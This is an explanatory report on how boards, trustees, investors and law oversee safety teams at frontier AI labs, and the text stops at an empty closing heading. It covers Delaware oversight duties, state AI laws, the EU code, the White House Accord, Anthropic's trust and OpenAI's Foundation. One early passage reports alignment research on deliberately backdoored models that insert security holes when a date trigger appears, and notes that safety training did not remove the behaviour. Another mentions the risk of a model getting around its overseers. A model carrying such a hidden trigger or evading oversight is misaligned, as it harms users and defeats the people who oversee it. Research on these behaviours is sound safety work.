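# How boards, investors and parent companies oversee safety teams at frontier AI labs

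## Safety teams at AI companies and the people above them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Some of the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. These companies employ safety teams, whose staff study, test for or reduce a model's dangers, or advise on whether to release it. Many also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for how the company must test its models for severe dangers and respond to the results. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one by 2025.

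Safety teams rarely make the final decisions. The people above them are the chief executive, the board of directors and whoever elects the board, which may be ordinary shareholders, founders with extra votes, a parent company or a group of trustees. For these people, overseeing a safety team means learning what it finds, taking part in the decisions that depend on its findings, and making sure it can continue its work.

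### What the teams do

AI companies divide safety work differently and often rename their teams, but most of the work falls under alignment research, testing for dangerous capabilities, product safeguards or security.

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. They sometimes build flawed models on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to insert security holes into code when the date appeared to be the following year, then found that standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the leader of the team behind this work said such models are worth building because they provide test cases for any argument that a system is safe, and concrete evidence if somebody ever has to argue for a pause.

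Capability testers try to establish how much harm a person could do with a model's help, or a model could do alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's published account of the model's tests, describes how specialists in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model. They then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed for novel weapons. That conclusion rests more on judgment than on measurement, because the panel was small and its ratings varied widely.

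Safeguards staff create the filters, monitoring and usage rules for models that customers use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because malicious users can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. A block that broad also stops students and drug researchers. How strict to make the filter is therefore also a commercial decision, which safeguards staff are unlikely to make alone.

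Security staff keep the model from being stolen and limit what it can reach inside the company. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI isolated its development systems more strictly and encrypted the model's checkpoints, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Checkpoints are copies of the model that engineers save during training, and a thief who copied an unprotected one could run the model without the filters.

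### The staff and the decisions

People above a safety team have two things to oversee: the staff and the decisions the staff inform. Overseeing the staff covers how many there are, how much money and computing power they get, who can hire or dismiss them, whom they report to, and whether their pay depends on the company's sales. The decisions are whether to start or continue training a model, whether to allow internal use (the company's own use of a model before or without releasing it), and whether to release it to customers or the public.

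A model may be in use inside a company for weeks before the release decision, which gets most of the attention. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described holding a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use for the first time, because it was concerned that the model might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24. Testing then revealed a large jump in its ability to find and exploit security flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence, though its safety framework did not require this restriction. Anthropic added in a footnote that its risk assessment informs decisions about whether and how to continue training a model, as well as whether to release it.

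A safety team can produce good papers on a decision while the team itself is in trouble. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which tested models for severe dangers, and had moved senior members elsewhere. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this, with a spokesperson saying that research leaders for each danger all reported to the head of safety. On September 3 the company released Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its own framework, with a detailed account of the safety work. A director could have read that account and still not known whether the testers had lost people or time, and neither the newspaper's report nor the company's denial settles that point. A company can also fail in the opposite way, by funding a safety team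 well but not requiring anyone to act on its findings.

### Boards, shareholders, parent companies

A board of directors has legal authority over a company as a whole but does not run it from day to day. It chooses and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Directors do much of the board's detailed work in committees, small groups that each take on one subject, such as accounts, pay or safety. An independent director is one who is not an employee and has no tie to the company likely to sway their vote.

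In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors select the managers, according to *Spotlight on Proxy Matters* from the SEC, the US markets regulator. Most companies hold an election at least once a year, and a shareholder who dislikes how directors run the company can vote against them or sell the shares. Shareholders may also vote on mergers and some matters of policy, but they do not normally vote on whether to release a product. A company can issue supervoting shares, which carry a larger portion of the votes than of the company's value, so founders can keep control after selling most of the company.

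A parent company owns enough of another company to control it, and often owns all of it. Alphabet, for example, owns Google DeepMind. The parent's board usually has the real authority over the AI lab, which is one of several businesses that board oversees.

Some frontier developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form of for-profit company available in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into the company's founding document. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that in a traditional Delaware corporation, the ultimate purpose of a decision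 is to advance shareholder value. PBC directors may therefore give up revenue for the sake of safety, but they are not obliged to do so in any particular case, because the statute sets no weights for the three interests.

### From a tester to the people who elect the board

A finding starts with a tester who runs an evaluation and writes up the result, which colleagues then check for mistakes. At Anthropic, under an earlier version of its framework, the team that built flawed models also acted as a "second line of defense" and looked for weaknesses in the safety reports before the chief executive and a designated officer made their decision. Next, a senior official or a small group of advisers turns the evidence into a formal finding or a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate usually decides. A board committee may review the decision and in some companies may block it. The full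 board can replace the chief executive, and those who elect the directors can replace them.

The lower part of this chain can move very fast. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of test results on Astra, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Directors who meet quarterly would learn of such a finding long afterwards unless someone had a duty to call them.

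Safety findings lose detail as they move up to executives and directors. The system card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Its summary rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low" in the previous assessment, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A director who received only the new rating would not know whether the model had become more dangerous or the company had become less sure of what it knew, and those call for different responses.

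People nearer the top also have less precise powers. A tester can repeat a test and a chief executive can hold back a model for a week, but the people who elect directors can mostly just change the directors. When Anthropic's trustees were still gaining the right to elect a majority of its board, a spokesperson said the trustees could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. A company can write more specific powers for them into its framework. Under Anthropic's current one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trustees must both approve going ahead when the case for it rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists.

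Outsiders often cannot tell who has the final say. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked the law scholar Kevin Frazier who would decide whether Anthropic should release a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit mandate in the company's share prospectus to leave that decision to the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides, but a committee of the controlling nonprofit's directors has the authority to halt a release. That authority matters only if the committee hears about the problem in time and is willing to act.

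### Why the overseers are at a disadvantage

Directors are mostly part-time and do not run tests, so they learn about a model largely from the managers whose choices they are supposed to judge. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a monitoring and reporting system. However, managers build that system and decide much of what goes into it.

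In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how boards handle safety disputes, but better evidence that directors can come to doubt what managers tell them and then be unable to enforce their strongest legal power, dismissing the chief executive.

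Candid managers would not solve the problem, because they are unsure too. Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos Preview card that it had found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgment. One proposed remedy is internal audit, a unit that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such a unit could give boards firmer assurance than tests of individual models do. It relies on auditing standards and the theory of risk, not on a trial at an AI company. Some companies do not mention internal audit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one framework scored zero for internal audit, external audit and a board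 risk committee because it mentioned none of them, though a company may have arrangements that its framework leaves out.

Better information matters more because people in the chain of oversight have reasons to want different things from the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and includes a warning that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society. The company receives the revenue, but most of the harm would fall on people outside it.

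An example with invented figures shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose that releasing a model three months early earns its developer $2 billion and adds a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs society $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion. If the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Early release then leaves the owners $1 billion better off on average, and society as a whole, including the owners, $3 billion worse off. This calculation leaves out what customers gain from having the model sooner, which could be large enough to turn society's loss into a gain. But the owners would choose early release either way, so the public can learn little from their choice about whether early release benefits society.

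In practice, managers do not always put financial returns first. Anthropic voluntarily restricted Mythos Preview. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the company has also warned investors that its structure may produce decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of their shares. But the managers made those choices themselves, and oversight matters most when managers want to choose differently. The outsiders who would bear the harm have no vote, and even in a public benefit corporation, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance of interests.

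Outsiders are also the last to learn what happens inside AI companies. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit in September 2026, does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he urged the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That advice is sound but hard to follow, because, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, it is difficult to know how well a company is governed when it does not have to publish much.

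### Five questions to put to any company

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, the outside body that Meta launched in 2019 to review how it polices its platforms. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they argue that overseers need the power to bind the company, funding that it cannot take back, control over their own membership, standards that it cannot change for convenience, and openness about how they decide. They are recommending something close to the body they belong to, and a company's own directors can never be as independent of the company. Still, an investor, a regulator or a new director could ask whether a company's board meets most of these conditions.

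1. Who appoints the directors? The answer should cover who can remove them, and whether those people grow richer when the company grows faster.
2. What may the safety committee do? It may be able to stop a release, or only to ask for more tests or give advice. Its powers may also end at release and leave out training and internal use.
3. What does the committee learn, and from whom? A committee that hears only from the chief executive is in a weaker position than one that can question testers alone, read the full results and hire its own experts.
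4. Who decides? There should be a named person or body for training, for internal use and for release, and a rule for what happens when the safety team objects.
5. Who pays? Somebody sets the safety team's budget, computing power and salaries, and it matters whether that same person can cut them after an unwelcome finding.

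## What law and public commitments require of directors

A company's directors can answer most of those questions however they like, but the law sets a minimum, which is lower than many people expect. That minimum comes from Delaware's courts, the statute on public benefit corporations, new state laws on frontier AI and European Union rules. Six companies have also made a public promise about their boards in the White House Accord of September 2026, which has no legal force.

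### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company and those it serves. In the 1990s Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million to resolve charges that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money they win goes to the company. They argued that directors could breach their duty by failing to notice wrongdoing. The case settled in 1996 without the directors paying anything. In approving the settlement, the judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them the information they need, including whether the company is obeying the law. He added that such a claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

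Delaware's Supreme Court turned the Caremark opinion into a test in Stone v. Ritter (2006). A plaintiff must show that the directors either utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring its warnings. In both cases the directors must have known that they were not doing their job, so even severe carelessness is not enough. Knowingly neglecting this duty counts as bad faith. Most large Delaware companies have charters that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no charter can protect them from paying damages for bad faith.

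Most of these suits fail before a court hears any evidence. The plaintiff usually has to show, with specific facts, that the board could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. The plaintiff cannot yet question witnesses or demand emails, and relies mainly on records that the company must hand over on request. In 2025 Delaware limited those records largely to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A board with almost any working oversight system can defeat a claim that it had none, and very few minutes record directors deciding to ignore a warning. Courts are also reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because they had taken a bad risk but had not knowingly let the company break the law.

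Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made it easier to sue directors for failing to set up a system of oversight. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had safety manuals and government inspections, and its managers discussed operations with the board. But the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report problems to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make its own effort to monitor it rather than rely on what managers chose to mention.

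The Boeing case of 2021 applied this reasoning to a much larger company. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. They also alleged that managers had no set procedure for reporting on safety and did so when they chose to, mostly with good news, and that employees' safety complaints did not reach the directors. The court also let a claim of the second kind proceed, because the directors had allegedly treated the first crash as a publicity problem and had not investigated whether the aircraft was safe. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

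In January 2023, Judge Travis Laster ruled in a case about McDonald's that the duty of oversight also applies to officers, the senior managers who run a company. Shareholders had accused the head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information, usually within their own area, and must report serious warnings to those above them. Weeks later, he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded once they learned of the problem. If the same reasoning holds at a frontier developer, an officer in charge of safety who knowingly hides an alarming test result from the board could be personally liable.

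A directors' lawyer can plan as if dangerous capabilities were "mission critical" without waiting for a court to decide that they are. The simplest protection is to have what Blue Bell and Boeing lacked: a committee responsible for model safety, a regular place on the agenda, a written rule on what managers must report and when, and minutes showing that directors asked questions. A board could do all of this and still oversee safety badly, because the legal test concerns good faith, not results. Delaware law also does not govern the directors of every developer. SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in 2026. It had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs its directors.

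### What a public benefit corporation adds

PBC directors have the same duty of oversight, as well as a duty to balance shareholders' returns against other interests. Courts will rarely overturn the balance directors choose. Under the statute, a decision stands if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict. Directors owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit, so someone harmed by a model could not sue them for striking the wrong balance, though other laws might give that person a claim against the company.

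Shareholders who sue to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. For a listed company worth $1.75 trillion, the threshold would be $2 million, which a wealthy individual or a small foundation could meet. Two percent of that company would be $35 billion, which only a few of the world's largest investors could reach. Unlisted companies are always subject to the 2% threshold, so plaintiffs would need $10 billion of shares in one worth $500 billion. Delaware extended this rule in 2020 to every type of suit over the balancing duty, and its 2025 reform of corporate law did not change the threshold.

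A shareholder who qualifies still has little reason to sue. Directors without a conflict of interest will usually owe no damages for getting the balance wrong, because under the 2020 amendments such a failure does not count as bad faith unless the company's charter says it does. A shareholder who won would therefore mostly get a court order to the company, which might reduce the value of their own investment. In May 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that no Delaware PBC had been held liable for failing to pursue its mission, and that legal scholars could not find a case enforcing such a mission.

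That record was one reason people opposed OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a PBC. Tyler Whitmer, a member of a coalition opposing the plan, told Obsolete that it would move enforcement of the mission from state attorneys general to "self interested shareholders". OpenAI later signed an agreement with California's Attorney General that includes safety terms, which keeps a public official involved. Other PBCs have no such arrangement by default, and the law does much more to protect their directors' freedom to put safety first than to help anyone make them do it.

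### State laws on frontier AI

California became the first state to regulate frontier developers when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Among other things, it must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its own procedures, and how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers (DLA Piper, 2025). The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

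New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to the California law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The amended act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", so a board that looks only at public releases would miss the decisions about internal use.

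Neither law requires companies to have a board committee or directors to approve the framework. A company could satisfy the governance clause by describing a committee of managers. California requires companies to report to directors on concerns that staff raise through an anonymous channel, but a board that wants to see test results will have to arrange that itself.

Directors could simply ask to see whatever the company sends the regulator. In New York, large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the current deadline as 30 days after the end of each quarter. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. A board that meets four times a year could easily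 hear of an incident after the state does. New York keeps both kinds of report out of public records, so investors and the public will not see them. Starting in 2028, however, the state will publish anonymized information about incidents.

New York also requires large developers to register by January 1, 2027, and disclose their major owners. A private developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. For a publicly traded one, the threshold is 50%, according to the New York State Senate's text. Founders who hold most of the votes but less than half of the shares might therefore not be disclosed.

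An Illinois law that takes effect on the same day adds a requirement for independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Directors who can read the audit would then have a legally required check by someone outside the company, which neither California nor New York guarantees them.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers boards in much more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, and Meta refused to sign.

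Under that chapter, a company assigns oversight of its most serious risks to a specific board committee or another suitable independent body. It makes particular executives responsible for managing those risks, and puts someone who does not also run the risky business activity in charge of supporting and monitoring that work. Another person or unit, such as a head of internal audit, gives the board assurance that the process is adequate. The board must also monitor whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is the closest any rule in force comes to requiring directors to protect a safety team's resources, though companies judge how much is enough.

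The penalties differ even more than the duties do.

| Law | In force | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, for makers of general-purpose models | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

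California's maximum penalty is $1 million. Some older summaries give $10 million, but an analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the figure before the bill passed. New York can also charge $1,000 a day for certain failures to register or for false information in a registration. Both sums are small for a large developer. Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A European fine would concern any board, because it could reach $900 million for a company with $30 billion in turnover.

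The state laws may affect directors more by exposing them to liability under Delaware law than through the fines they impose. Both states penalize a large developer that does not comply with its own framework, so skipping a promised test can now be illegal. Delaware's courts are most willing to find bad faith when directors knowingly let a company break the law. A director who learned of the skipped test and did nothing would therefore be in a much weaker position than Citigroup's directors were. This is an inference from cases about other industries, and a plaintiff would still have to prove what the director knew. Companies also write their own frameworks, so they can make compliance easier by promising less.

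### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The document is very short and commits the companies to four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
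2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The fourth point is worded more strongly than anything in the state laws. The committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" as well as from the internal and external auditors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). On a plain reading, directors should hear from the people who do the work, not only from the chief executive. The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated". This goes beyond the honest effort to monitor the company that Delaware law requires, because it makes directors answerable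 for the result.

But the accord does not specify how the committee should get that result. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no rules on how the committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord does not mention a power to stop training or delay a release. It also sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard or testing methods, and companies do not have to publish the results. A company could choose an inexperienced auditor, pay for a narrow review and keep the report private while still complying with the text.

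The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3, 2026, the White House announced several after meeting with the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

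The accord's commitment on boards is its weakest. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance with the accord. The other commitments have no such qualification. Stan notes that the accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on December 31 would have a month before the committee met, so the committees may well have only managers' accounts to review at their first meetings. A director on one of these committees could ask for a date for the audit report and schedule a second meeting to discuss it.

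### When a company breaks its promise

The accord sets no penalty for companies that miss these dates, and no agency is responsible for checking. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, suggested a possible tougher arrangement in which auditors would report to boards, while officials could verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He said the government would not simply take the companies' word that they had done the work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The December announcement did not include this arrangement.

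Other laws could still apply to a company whose conduct contradicts its public statements. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. The commission's chairman is another vice chair of the task force. A company that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned would be an obvious target. New York will prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that copies the accord's commitments into its safety framework makes them enforceable in both California and New York, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave them out.

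Directors should know what their company has promised, and to whom. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm expects the new Congress to examine how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Lawmakers as well as judges could read a board committee's minutes, and minutes that record only a presentation by managers would do little to show that the committee exercised oversight.

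Congress or Delaware could also turn the promise into law. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposed amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee, more than a year before six companies voluntarily agreed to something similar. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Any such law would have to settle questions the accord leaves open, including who counts as independent and whether the committee can stop a release.

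## Trusts and nonprofits that appoint the directors

Directors have the most reason to listen to the people who can replace them. In most companies those people are shareholders, who usually want their shares to gain value. Anthropic and OpenAI instead let a body with a public mission choose most or all of the directors. Anthropic's is a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of the business it controls.

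### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In the announcement, it argued that customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company but the general public cannot, and that AI might affect the public far more than most products do. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation did not give the public any power over the directors, because only shareholders could elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic wanted the trust to act as "a different kind of stockholder", one with no interest in the share price.

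The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form allowed by Delaware law in which trustees serve an aim rather than particular people. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic balances profit against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect them. This trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company itself can do so, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees may have to resist the commercial interests of these same parties. Morley, Berger and Simmerman worked on the project as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know the documents well but are not neutral.

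The trustees' power over the board comes from a single Class T share. It carries no claim on profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but it lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. They started with one seat out of five and were to gain a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that their appointees now made up a majority of the board. The trustees choose four of the seven directors.

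According to Longterm Wiki, a website that uses a language model to check its entries, the last step of the phase-in came in November 2024. If that is correct, the trustees had the right to appoint a majority of the board for about 17 months before they used it.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Parallax, an anonymous website, named only three trustees serving in spring 2026. If three trustees decide by majority vote, two of them could determine who controls Anthropic's board.

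To choose directors well, trustees need to know how the company is doing. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues write that the company may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. They do not mention regular briefings on safety tests, so trustees may need to know about a problem before they can ask about it.

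### Changing or removing the trust

Trustees and shareholders can agree to change the trust's powers. Until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on changes with the directors. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" and justifies it by saying that companies rarely get something so new right on the first try. The required supermajority was designed to grow with the trust's power.

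One reported figure for that supermajority is 85% of the votes, from a version of Anthropic's charter that predates the company's stock market listing. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, shareholders needed 75% until November 2025, or could use an alternative route that depended on the votes of particular groups, including the founders. The 85% threshold that followed was also one of two routes. Anthropic has since reorganized its shares into five classes, and news reports on its 2026 prospectus do not repeat the 85% figure, so it may no longer apply.

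The prospectus states that directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions even if the trust lost its Class T share to somebody not bound by Anthropic's mission, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the trust, since shareholders have little reason to enforce them and the public cannot.

### The OpenAI Foundation's rights

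OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Its first restructuring proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to drop that idea and obtained commitments from it before letting the new structure go ahead in October 2025.

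The Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation has the sole right to appoint the commercial company's directors for as long as it holds those shares, and it can also remove them. The company must get the Foundation's written approval before it does any of the following:

- amends its corporate governance guidelines;
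- changes the mission in its charter;
- agrees to a sale of the company or of material assets;
- issues more Class N shares;
- creates other shares that can vote on directors, with some exceptions;
- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

These rights protect the Foundation's position but give it little say in how the company operates. They do not cover the budget, the choice of chief executive or model training. For safety decisions, the Foundation relies on its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

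Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a group that had opposed the original plan, points out that the charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carried a vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, it would take about 90% of the remaining votes to pass. Shareholders could not choose the replacement either, because only the Foundation can appoint one. Their power therefore mostly lets them pressure individual directors, but it would grow if the Foundation's stake shrank.

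The Foundation must give California's Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The Attorney General can hire experts to review most of these changes at the Foundation's expense. The agreement does not give the Attorney General a veto, but three weeks is long enough to prepare a lawsuit. The agreement also does not stop the Foundation's board from giving up the Foundation's Class N shares. It doesn't list this as an event that requires notice, although it might well count as a change of control.

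The Foundation's directors answer to a more independent enforcer than Anthropic's trustees do. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The attorney general could therefore act if the directors neglected the mission, without owning shares or needing the company's permission. But attorneys general have many other duties, and their successors may care less about AI.

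### The overlap between OpenAI's boards

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the seven, so he belongs to the body that appoints the directors who can dismiss him. In July 2026 the Foundation added two people to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY.

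OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, a second Foundation director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It met that deadline in September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and safety committee. The Foundation also made him an observer on the company's board, so he can attend its meetings but not vote.

California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit). On a strict reading, a director already serving in October 2025 might have had to leave the company's board. Delaware asked only for two directors who do not serve on both boards, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

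If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee, so most of them are judging themselves when they assess the company's directors. As Foundation directors they must serve the mission, while as company directors they may weigh shareholders' returns on matters other than safety and security.

Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on those duties. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer help teach it. The training can teach directors which duty applies to a decision, but it cannot give the Foundation a second opinion on that decision.

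An overlap between the boards lets the Foundation hear about the company's plans early, because the shared directors attend the company's board meetings. A fully separate board might depend on whatever the company chose to send. OpenAI's two nonprofit-only directors can attend the company's board meetings but not vote, which gives the Foundation much of the same information with less conflict of interest. The Foundation could appoint more directors on those terms.

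### Pressure from investors and founders

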